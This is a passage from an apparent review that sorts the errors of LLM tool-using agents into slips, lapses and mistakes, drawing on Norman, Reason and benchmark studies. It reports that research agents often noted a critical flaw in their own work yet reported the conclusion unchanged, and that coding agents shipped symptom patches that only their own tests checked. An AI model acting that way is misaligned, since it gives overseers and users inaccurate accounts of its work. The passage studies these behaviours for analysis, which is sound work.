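(*PALADIN* (2025), a later paper on tool failures, attributes a different seven to ToolScan, including "Tool Output Hallucination", which is not in the original.)

Errors of name, type and format look most like slips, because the prompt specifies what the model should write. One model had to check whether a web domain was available and wrote "True" in quotation marks, which made it text, but the tool needed the bare value True. The error probably didn't come from a wrong plan.

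But the details of a malformed call can change how the error is classified. Another model had to find horror films released between 1970 and 2020 with a minimum rating of 7. The tool's arguments were called `startyear`, `endyear` and `minimdb`, but the model wrote `releasestart`, `releaseend` and `imdbrating`. Because it invented three plausible names in one call, the error looks more like a guess at what such a tool would probably accept than a miswritten name.

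Invented tools and repeated calls look more like mistakes than slips. When Kokane and colleagues added requirements unrelated to the available tools, most models called nonexistent tools more often, perhaps to meet the new requirements. Some smaller models kept repeating the same failing call despite instructions not to. Kokane and colleagues attribute this to the model's "internal belief" that the call would solve the query. That would make the repetition a mistake, but they don't show that the model had this belief.

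Missing calls and wrong values could be either slips or mistakes. Missing calls were the most common problem in ToolScan. GPT models sometimes answered the first of several questions and stopped, which may be a lapse. Models also confused tools with similar names, for instance searching patents by title alone when the query also gave a date. This is an error in choosing the tool, but ToolScan counts it as an omission because the right call never appears.

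Some wrong values are not slips. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study of requests that left out information the tool required. Models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. A model that writes "60" for a meeting length it was never given has not slipped, because a slip is a departure from a sound plan and the model had no correct value to enter.

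### When a malformed call is a slip

The same reasoning applies to format. A malformed call is a slip only if the model knew the required format, and having the format in the prompt doesn't prove that it did. In ToolScan, GPT-4 made no format errors. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was given the same instructions but scored 0.11 on a scale where 1 means no errors. A model that fails nearly every time lacks the skill or can't use its instructions, so "slip" is not a useful description. The term would fit much better if GPT-4 dropped a bracket once in a thousand calls.

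Sometimes the call is fine and the software reading it is at fault. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a model that wrote tool calls in its own format, which the standard scoring program couldn't read. The program rated only about a fifth of the model's output as valid. It also counted unreadable calls as no call at all, so it scored the model as correctly declining to call a tool in 97.5 per cent of the cases where none applied. Verma excluded the model from the comparison.

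### How constrained decoding works

Developers can prevent malformed calls altogether with a technique called constrained decoding. A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Normally the software picks from all of them. Under constrained decoding, it first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, given a schema that specifies the names and types of the arguments. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

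new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose, for simplicity, that each number in the duration field for Leo's meeting is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, 0.25 to 30 and 0.15 to 180. The schema requires a whole number, so the software rules out the quotation mark. The probability of 30 rises to 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625, and that of 180 rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375. The model can no longer produce a value of the wrong type, but the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong duration, 180, and the right one, 30, is unchanged because both are whole numbers.

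Developers could tighten the schema, for instance by capping meetings at two hours, but this would reject 180 minutes and still accept an incorrect 60. A schema could reject every wrong value only if it already specified the correct one.

(Some newer models, called diffusion language models, fill in several positions at once, so checking each token separately isn't enough. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a model that has to write a two-character number. It could write "1." or ".1", but if it chooses each character independently it may take the point from both and write "..". This is a lot like Norman's "clut", and here the mechanism is known.)

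### What constrained decoding fixes

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. It raised the share of valid outputs to 100 per cent for every model, from between 78.6 and 100 per cent without it. In one task, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", instead of as numbers. Constrained decoding raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100 per cent. These errors are about as close to pure slips of execution as the evidence offers, because the models had read the prices correctly.

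Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without constrained decoding. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. A second model produced both calls under one form of the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Verma found similar results with somewhat larger models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. For one model, constrained decoding raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that the gain in correct calls came from fixing the format of calls that already had the right content. Constrained decoding made no difference for two other models, which already wrote valid calls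 every time and got just over half of them right.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case in which enforcing the output format made wrong values much more common. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, had to turn 200 requests into calendar events. Every call was valid whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or the software enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct calls from 91.5 to 48 per cent. In one of the enforced calls, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting, although the date, time, attendee and topic were all correct.

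All 104 failures under the constraint included a wrong duration, and in 102 of them that was the only error. Ray's general explanation is that a small model has little spare capacity, so following a schema competes with solving the task. That may be true, but it doesn't by itself explain why nearly all the errors were in one field. On Ray's other tasks, the constraint made one small model more accurate, so the effect isn't universal.

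These durations are hard to classify. The same model usually got them right when left alone, so it could evidently understand the requests. The errors appeared when the software choosing its tokens changed, so they were unintended but not quite the model's own slips.

Constraining a model's output can also impair its decision about whether to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three small models requests for which none of ten listed tools was suitable. The models answered either freely or under software that restricted them to one line containing a tool's name or "None". The restriction reduced correct refusals in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. It also turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of those had contained no readable answer before. The restriction helped when one of the tools was suitable.

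Janghoon Lee also describes a study by Li and colleagues (2026) in which a schema stopped some models from calling tools at all, because it disallowed the bracket that those models use to begin a call. Such a model could plan a call correctly but be unable to make it, and to an observer this would look like a dropped step.

### Norman's slips in agents

Some agent errors look very much like the slips in Norman's collection.

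Norman sums up capture errors in the warning "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." An agent would make one if it typed a common command instead of the rare one it had planned. In ToolScan, several models may have made capture errors when they ignored requests to sort or limit their results and used the tool's default settings. Devstral-small may have made one too when it wrote its reproduction test first even though it was told to write it after the patch. Confirming this would take evidence that the agent had planned to do the unusual thing and that the usual thing was more common in its training, and neither study provides both.

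In a description error, a person acts on the wrong one of two similar objects. Norman describes someone who meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers on the same counter. The patent searches with similar names fit this pattern, and so does an agent's edit to utils/timer.py when its plan named utils/time.py. Kokane and colleagues also found that models did worse in environments where the tools' names were more alike. That is only a correlation, based on ten queries per environment. Tools with similar names also often have similar functions, so a model may have misunderstood the tools instead of mixing them up.

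Data-driven errors are triggered by something in the surroundings. Norman's main example is the Stroop effect, in which people find it very hard to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. The text an agent is given can trigger similar errors. Janghoon Lee cites work by Luo and colleagues (2026) on requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, in which models often chose the right tool but filled in the arguments in the user's language when the tool expected English. The models could have simply copied the user's words, but as with the other types, the error might instead come from a wrong assumption that the tool accepts any language.

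### Lapses: dropped steps and forgotten constraints

Agents also skip and repeat steps, as people do when an intention loses activation. An agent asked two questions may answer only one, and an agent asked to search the web and then send an email may do the search but never send the email. Albayaydh and colleagues report that agents planning a trip lose track of more constraints as the number of constraints grows. They also report that coding agents in long sessions reread files they have already processed and repeat calls that have already failed.

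Someone who pours a second kettle of water into a full teapot has forgotten the first, but an agent that repeats a call usually still has the first call and its result in its input. Albayaydh and colleagues describe web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks, but on fewer than 10 per cent when researchers placed the same tasks within a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the input.

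Verma's tests of long inputs show how a model can have information but fail to use it. An 8-billion-parameter model found planted text in all 30 trials at every length up to about 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a value through six successive changes spread through the text, it was right in all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens but in only 9 at 16,000. Larger models of the same family stayed correct up to 28,000 tokens, so this isn't a fixed limit of language models. The two tests used different materials, but the contrast suggests that a model may still be able to retrieve a "forgotten" constraint if someone asks for it. People have similar lapses, such as driving past the fish store and remembering the fish only at home.

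Reason explains lapses in people by saying that their attention was elsewhere at the critical moment. No equivalent cause has been established in language models. Most of them have a component called attention, which determines how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next token, but the shared name isn't evidence that they fail the way people do. Irrelevant text and long histories make agents perform worse. Calling this distraction describes the behaviour but doesn't yet explain it, so it would be risky to infer, for example, that an agent slips more on easy tasks because its mind wanders.

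### Straying from the usual path

The evidence so far concerns single calls or short sequences. *Capable but Unreliable* (Wilson Lee, 2026) examines whole trajectories to find out why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in ordinary office and professional software. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. In 515 model-task pairs, 22.5 per cent of those with three complete runs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Wilson Lee compares the successes and failures within each pair, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference.

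The comparison depends on what Wilson Lee calls the canonical path. For each task, this is the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, counting only runs by models from other families. A run's adherence to the path is

adherence = tools in both the run and the path ÷ tools in either

One task is to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from a structured data source. The path has three tools, which fetch data in JSON format, write a file and declare the task done. A run that used only the JSON tool and an HTML tool would score 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

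In the 488 combinations with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077. Wilson Lee estimates that a difference this large goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap shrank but did not disappear after correcting for run length and for tools that were obvious from the task. It was not clear in the first half of a run, became detectable three-quarters of the way through and was largest at the end. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too.

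Wilson Lee concludes that agents fail because they gradually drift away from the path, and that each departure makes another more likely.

The association seems solid, but the causal claim goes too far. It rests on the assumption that the randomness in a model's sampling is unrelated to which runs would succeed anyway. That is plausible, and it makes the runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't make adherence random. If an agent passes a wrong date to the right tool, gets an empty result, tries several other tools and gives up, the wrong date has caused both the low adherence and the failure. Wilson Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out a hidden cause of this kind, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the path midway.

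The gap may also appear late because the path often includes the tools that finish the job, such as the one that writes the file. A run that never gets that far will score lower at the end because it didn't finish. You would also expect clustering from an agent that takes a sensible alternative route, since that route may need several calls to the same unusual tool. Successful runs showed clustering too, though slightly less of it.

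The same doubts apply to the paper's practical estimate. Wilson Lee calculates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. The calculation, which nobody has yet tested by restarting runs, assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do, and that following it produces success.

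Even if the causal claim were right, the departures wouldn't necessarily be slips. Wilson Lee's measure compares an agent with what other models usually did, not with the agent's own plan. An agent can leave the usual path on purpose because its plan is bad, or because its plan is good but unusual. The measure also misses many slips because it records only the names of the tools. An agent's score doesn't change if it edits utils/timer.py instead of utils/time.py, books three hours instead of 30 minutes, or makes the same call twice.

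Wilson Lee's own example is a pair of runs on the milestone task that began with the same five calls. The successful run finished on the sixth. The other fetched a page as HTML instead, made 32 more off-path calls, and stopped without writing the file. It left the path only about a sixth of the way through, so it is a weak example of gradual drift. The list of calls doesn't show whether the agent meant to fetch HTML. If it did, perhaps because it wanted data that the JSON lacked, that call was not a slip. The unwritten file might still be a lapse, but only if the agent had planned to write it and lost track of the plan during those 32 calls.

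## Rule-based mistakes: a familiar solution in the wrong situation

An agent can also fail by applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. The coding agent in the date example did this when it used a standard off-by-one fix on a faulty time-zone conversion.

### How one rule wins over another

In *Human Error*, Reason describes stored rules as competitors, since several may fit a situation at once. Which one a person applies depends on:

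- *Match*: the rule's conditions have to fit the situation, though a partial fit may be enough.
- *Strength*: a rule that has often worked before is more likely to win.
- *Specificity*: a rule that describes the situation in detail tends to beat a general one.
- *Support*: a rule does better if it agrees with the other rules and information active at the time.

The off-by-one repair is an attractive choice because it matches a date that is one day late and programmers use it constantly. If the agent has just fixed two other off-by-one errors in the same project, those fixes also make it a more likely choice. The agent could still choose a more specific rule if it had one, such as "when dates are wrong only for events near midnight, check the time zone".

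People are especially likely to misapply a good rule the first time they meet an exception, because the rule has always worked and they have no specific rule for the exception. Reason thinks people acquire such specific rules largely by making this kind of error. Evidence that the general rule doesn't apply, which he calls a countersign, may be visible but outnumbered by signs that it does. The low-level alarm at Oyster Creek was a countersign to the operators' reading of the water gauge.

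A bad rule fails even in the situations it is meant for. For example, an agent might stop a function from crashing by catching every error it raises and carrying on, which leaves the underlying fault in place. Someone who misapplies a good rule needs to learn an exception, but someone with a bad rule needs to replace it.

### Changing one condition

Researchers test language models for this kind of mistake by changing one condition in a well-known problem so that the answer changes, then checking whether the model still gives the old solution.

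Suppose the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day, and the whole city is infected after six days. Half the city was infected after five days, because the number doubled on the last day. If the number instead grows by the same amount every day, half the city is infected after three days. A solver who still answers five has applied the doubling rule to constant growth.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) altered problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to think step by step. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

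| Original problem | Altered problem | Accuracy on original | Accuracy on altered | Errors that reused the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two prices | Adding two distances that share a stretch of road | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| People working together | People walking together | 73.3% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Doubling | Constant growth | 86.8% | 12.5% | 51.4% |

In the distance problems, the models nearly always added the two distances, so they counted the shared stretch twice. The change to these problems also made them harder, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so the fall in accuracy is partly due to difficulty. The other two changes made the problems easier for people, but the models still did much worse.

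The human comparison rests on only one full set of answers, because five researchers from the same laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems. Their accuracy fell by 14 per cent on the distance problems and rose on the other two kinds.

Ma and colleagues also tried changing only the numbers in the virus problems. Average accuracy fell from 86.8 to 53.1 per cent with three new numbers, and to 20.9 per cent when letters replaced two of the numbers. The rule for exponential growth still applied, but more than nine in ten errors were in the method, not the arithmetic. The models may have learned a narrower rule, such as "take off one day", which works when the number doubles daily and the question asks about half, but not for exponential growth in general.

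A larger test gave similar results. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300 ÷ 130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

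DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5 out of 100 on the originals and 22.7 on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the altered problems, 29.9, and scored 86.1 on the originals. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. The drop is this large partly because Yan and colleagues selected original problems that leading models could already solve. But the low scores on the altered problems are striking on their own, given how simple the problems are.

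A model might reasonably treat "away from each other" as a typo and answer the question the user seemed to mean. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a note saying that the problems were correct and that the model should take them literally. Scores on the altered problems rose a little, but on average were still 47 points below scores on the original problems. The note also made some models pedantic. When asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and declined to answer.

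### Newer models and longer reasoning

These models are now old. Even in 2024, new numbers no longer affected o1-preview much, so it had overcome one of the weaknesses that Ma and colleagues found. But when the underlying principle changed, its accuracy was only 10 per cent.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions that needed no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, three days later.

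The models solved 84.9 per cent of the riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered versions, they had looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least, and Claude Opus 4.6's was among those that fell most. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Reason's account would predict this if memorisation made a rule stronger.

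A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5 per cent right on the riddles and 80.5 per cent on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so their participants mostly had no stored answer to misapply. The result therefore does not show that people resist strong rules better than models do.

All nine models answered without extended reasoning, the long working-out that many models can do first. It might have helped, because in Reason's account people escape a strong but wrong rule by stopping to think about the problem itself.

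In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning on 80 puzzles they had altered to have trivial solutions. Extended reasoning often made the results worse. Qwen3-32B solved 67.7 per cent of the puzzles without it and 37.2 per cent with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3 to 52.8 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66 per cent. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did better than the non-reasoning model it was compared with.

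Jang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning early raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent.

These were models from early 2025. The two studies leave open how 2026 models handle altered problems with extended reasoning switched on.

### Habits formed during a conversation

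People can also pick up a strong rule within minutes. Psychologists call this a mental set, or the Einstellung effect, and the classic demonstration is Abraham Luchins's water-jug problems. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure 100 units by filling the 127-unit jug, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice. After several problems that need this method, people get jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but many people miss the simpler solution, 23 − 3.

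*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) attributes the effect to memory and the tendency to save effort. Familiar strategies stay more active in long-term memory, so cues in a new problem easily bring them back.

An early attempt to reproduce the effect in language models found little. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by adding 5 and 9. Working through longer sums first did not change the number of steps in the models' correct answers. The models used more steps when prompted to reason step by step. Haq and colleagues interpret this as a mental set, but the models were only following the prompt. The study also used only six sums per condition, too few to give strong evidence for or against the effect.

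*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a much stronger test. In one part, a model receives a conversation of 30 to 40 exchanges in which every problem requires the same laborious strategy. It then gets a problem that looks like the others but has a short solution. The researchers compare its answer with the one it gives when it sees that last problem alone.

Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 71.0 out of 100 on this part without the conversation and 44.4 with it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 fell from 63.2 to 50.9. The best system for condensing the conversation or selecting from it brought Gemini back to 65.5 and Qwen to 56.6, still below their scores without the conversation.

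Not all of this is error in the ordinary sense. The scores combine correctness with qualities such as efficiency, and Wang and colleagues wanted final problems that the old strategy could in principle still solve. A model can therefore lose points even when it gets the right answer, if it uses a longer method than necessary, as Luchins's participants did.

Other answers are plainly wrong. In one number game, the model had to make 24 from 0, 2, 2 and 8. Without the earlier conversation, it found 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24, since 0! (zero factorial) equals 1. After a game it had solved with basic arithmetic, it wrote (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, although the left side is 32. The earlier game could reasonably suggest that the rules allow only basic arithmetic, but a sensible player who believed that would say there was no solution.

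Wang and colleagues don't report checking whether the length of the conversation alone could explain the harm on the laborious-strategy problems. They ruled that out for a different part of the benchmark, in which a strict output format from an earlier task carries over into a casual request. On a subset of those tasks, the average score was 92.3 with no history, 94.4 with a harmless history and 31.1 with a history that imposed the format.

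The benchmark also includes the reverse error, in which a model applies an exception to a case it doesn't cover. In one example, a user abuses the model for recommending epinephrine to a child whose rare condition makes the drug fatal, and later asks about a different, otherwise healthy child in anaphylactic shock. In cases like this, Gemini's correctness score was 66.4, compared with 91.1 when the history gave the same medical facts without the abuse. Reason would call this error a failure to apply a good rule. Qwen's overall score on these cases didn't fall when it saw the full conversation.

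### Stock repairs and outdated calls

These tests score answers to questions. An agent also sees the results of its actions, which could help it notice a misapplied rule or make it more confident in one.

Take an outdated library call. For years, Python programmers added rows to a table in the pandas library with a method called `append`, which version 2.0 removed. An agent that learned from older code may still use it. The call fails at once with an error message, which is about as clear a countersign as an agent can get. (The rule is still good in a project that uses an older version. If the agent has already read a file listing version 2.0, it had a countersign before it wrote the call.)

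The agent that subtracts a day, by contrast, sees its test pass, so the wrong repair looks like a success. Agents therefore probably correct outdated calls fairly quickly and leave many stock repairs in place, but the altered-problem studies don't test this.

The closest evidence from working agents is the software-repair study by Liu and colleagues, in which Devstral-small followed a familiar workflow against its instructions. This could equally be a rule-based mistake or a capture slip, and the same uncertainty applies to the altered problems.

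### Whether the model noticed the change

A critic could call all these errors slips of habit. The solver knows the cars are driving apart, and Norman's driver knows he wants fish, but both follow their usual routine anyway. Reason himself called both kinds of error strong-but-wrong.

We can test the objection by asking whether the model noticed the changed condition. If it didn't, the error is a mistake, because the model solved the problem it thought it had. If it noticed the change and then reverted to the old solution, the case for calling it a slip is stronger, since people who slip usually know about the change.

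Jang and colleagues measured separately whether a model noticed a problem's altered condition and whether it solved the problem. A second language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each reasoning trace reflected the problem's actual conditions, and the researchers then calculated accuracy for only the attempts where they did. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B noticed the altered condition in 96.3 per cent of its attempts at the puzzles and solved 38.3 per cent of those. So it noticed the change and still failed in roughly 59 of every 100 attempts, and failed without noticing in about three.

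These errors are mistakes, even though noticing a countersign and still failing can look like a slip. The models considered the countersign, argued it away, and then carried out the plan that followed. One puzzle about breeding rabbits specified that the pair was "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model decided that this must mean temporarily infertile and worked out the familiar Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model dismissed the statement as a typing error. Norman's driver, by contrast, makes a slip because he never decides against buying fish.

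Jang and colleagues sort the failures they saw into three patterns. In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps reinterpreting the question, and in *input distrust*, it assumes the user has made an error. Both involve a wrong judgement. In *partial instruction attention*, the model focuses on some instructions and neglects the rest. This is closer to a lapse if the model's plan had included the neglected instructions.

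They also measured how much of each trace resembled the solution to the original problem. In failed attempts by reasoning models, the resemblance tended to grow as the trace went on. This suggests that the models returned to the old solution gradually, though the measure would also rise if a model discussed the old solution only to reject it.

The judge may also count a model as having noticed a condition if the model copies it out without using it. For o4-mini, the judge found the condition in only 39.8 per cent of attempts at the puzzles, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't release that model's full reasoning.

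Whether an error is a slip or a mistake therefore depends on the plan the model forms after noticing, not on noticing alone. If the model writes in its trace that the cars are driving apart and will never meet, but still answers 2.3 hours, it has slipped. If it writes that the user must have meant "towards each other", the same answer is a mistake.

Measuring how common each case is would mean reading traces step by step. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) did something similar for altered logic puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, with separate labels for a premise that distorts the clues and for a wrong conclusion from a correct premise. They also had GPT-4o apply the labels, and it agreed with human annotators 71 per cent of the time.

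## Knowledge-based mistakes: wrong diagnosis and bad strategy

Reason thinks people are certain to make errors when no stored rule fits, but that these errors are useful because people usually find the answer by trial and error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he compares these errors to runway markers, which show how far it is safe to go.

People make knowledge-based mistakes because they can keep only a little in mind at once, have an incomplete picture of the situation, give too much attention to conspicuous facts, and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists several of these limits under knowledge-based performance, along with overconfidence and trouble with delayed feedback.

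### Which of these limits models share

A person weighing a third explanation may have forgotten the reading that ruled out the first. An agent's earlier readings usually stay in its input unless the scaffold shortens the history to save space, but the agent may still fail to use them, as Verma's tests of long inputs showed.

Agents seem to share the problem of an incomplete picture. *Failure as a Process* (2026) classifies the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. It separates false premises, where the agent assumes something untrue about the task or its environment, from missing competence and outside obstacles. False premises were the most common. After adopting one, an agent could reason consistently and still move further from the solution.

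Nobody has established that language models give too much weight to vivid evidence. Agents sometimes patch a bug's symptom, which is its most conspicuous part, and leave the cause alone, but they might do that because such patches are easier to write or more common in the code they learned from. To test whether prominence matters, an experimenter would have to present equally informative evidence in more and less prominent forms.

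Researchers have tested models for confirmation bias with the original human test. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time without learning whether the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess.

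In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode, using various hidden rules and up to 45 turns. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it. Among Wason's 29 participants, those who got the rule right at their first announcement had a ratio of 1.79, and the rest had a ratio of 0.24. With the standard instructions, every model had a ratio below 1, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

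A test that fits the guess can still be useful. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their hidden rules were generally broad, so the objection matters less here. The ratio also doesn't fully account for success. Switching on extended reasoning for Qwen3-32B lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14 but raised its success rate from 33 to 41 per cent.

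Two prompts designed to make people consider alternatives also helped models, mainly those that reasoned before answering. Their average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent. One of the prompts asks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its opposite. The five models that answered without extended reasoning did worse with this prompt, averaging 13 per cent instead of 19.

### From evidence to a revised plan

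An agent's diagnosis can fail while it is still gathering evidence. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can discover bugs in interactive software, follows each run through five stages. These are the averages over 14 agents:

| Stage reached | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found the feature containing the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% |
| Found the root cause | 43.8% |
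| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Fixed it and kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

A language model judged the first three stages using a description of the correct fix. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired phone numbers, addresses and notifications on an account page but never tried the ID photo upload, which had the bug. Other agents triggered the failure but didn't recognise that something had gone wrong.

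About seven in eight of the runs that identified the faulty behaviour also found its cause. So in this benchmark, far more runs fail because the agent doesn't notice what is wrong than because it misdiagnoses the cause. In Reason's scheme, problem solving starts when someone notices a problem, which means many of these runs fail before any knowledge-based reasoning begins.

The next step is to form a hypothesis. In a task based on Audiobookshelf, Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced the bug, a failed attempt to merge two authors, but blamed a case-sensitive lookup. The real cause was that the program inserted a duplicate entry. Merging two authors whose capitalisation already matched would have been a good way to tell the two explanations apart.

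Agents often choose tests that can't distinguish between possible explanations. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library, that none of the 19 agents in the study fixed. On certain Macs, a figure's resolution doubled when a user saved and reloaded it. The correct fix changes three lines in the code that prepares the figure for saving. The agent in the case study instead changed the code that scales figures for display, across four files.

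The same thing happened in most of the 12 bugs with small fixes that no agent solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they repaired the symptom or misjudged how broad the repair should be. Their patches passed the agents' own tests, which checked for the symptom they had just removed. We can't estimate how common the error is in general from these bugs, because they were selected for being unsolved. Some of these errors may be rule-based, since patching the place where a fault shows up is a standard repair.

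After the diagnosis, the agent needs a strategy. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to infer the quantities behind observed physical behaviour in six problems. Its overall score was its average improvement over a reference method. After the fourth attempt, the six scores were 0.93, 0.50, −2.38, 0.50, 0.38 and −12.1, for an average of −2.03.

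The worst score came from a problem about fluid flow through porous material. The agent saw this and wrote that it would make "one focused attempt". The attempt failed, and the agent decided it didn't have enough data to do better. It then spent its remaining effort raising the 0.38 to 0.79, which moved the average from −2.03 to −1.96. Improving the worst score by a single point, to −11.1, would have raised the average more than twice as much.

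Fei and colleagues call this a correct diagnosis with the wrong response. That seems right if the agent could have made further progress on the fluid problem, where it had already raised the score from −56.5. If the data really had run out, moving on was sensible. But the diagnosis itself was partly wrong, because the agent had counted five of its six results as wins when it had only four. It miscounted the −2.38, a score it never improved again, and so overlooked the second most valuable place to work.

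An agent has to revise its conclusions when the results contradict them. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks. In 82.5 per cent of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent recognised that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix, and it opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

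The 82.5 per cent figure comes from a judging agent that agreed fairly well with human experts overall (0.75, where 1 is perfect), but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in labels of this kind. Even a much lower figure would count against calling these errors knowledge-based mistakes, because the agent being judged had assessed its own work correctly and then failed to act on that assessment. That is more like a lapse, or even a violation, than a wrong diagnosis. Fei and colleagues point out that a self-review is just more text, and nothing in the scaffold requires the agent to change the report in response.

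An agent can also fail by never thinking of a second explanation, in which case the trajectory contains nothing for a reviewer to compare with the first.

### Scoring a plan without running it

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning separately from execution, using 4,209 cases and scoring the actions models propose without running them. In *holistic planning*, the model gets a request and a list of tools and must write the whole plan in advance, including every tool call, its arguments and the reason for it. In *step-wise planning*, the model sees a partly completed run, including the results so far, and proposes the next one to three actions.

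A language model then judges the proposal against a reference solution, though a different plan can pass if it would work. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on correctness, a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and any of six error labels that apply. The figures here are the percentages of holistic plans that contained each error:

| Error | What it covers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
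| Goal understanding | Misreads what the user wants | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out a required part of the task | 2.9 | 4.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4 | 24.4 | 43.7 |
| Logic | Puts steps in an impossible order or omits a prerequisite | 6.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Tool use | Misunderstands what a tool does | 2.3 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Hallucination | Relies on invented facts or results | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 |

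(In step-wise planning, the second category means stopping too early.)

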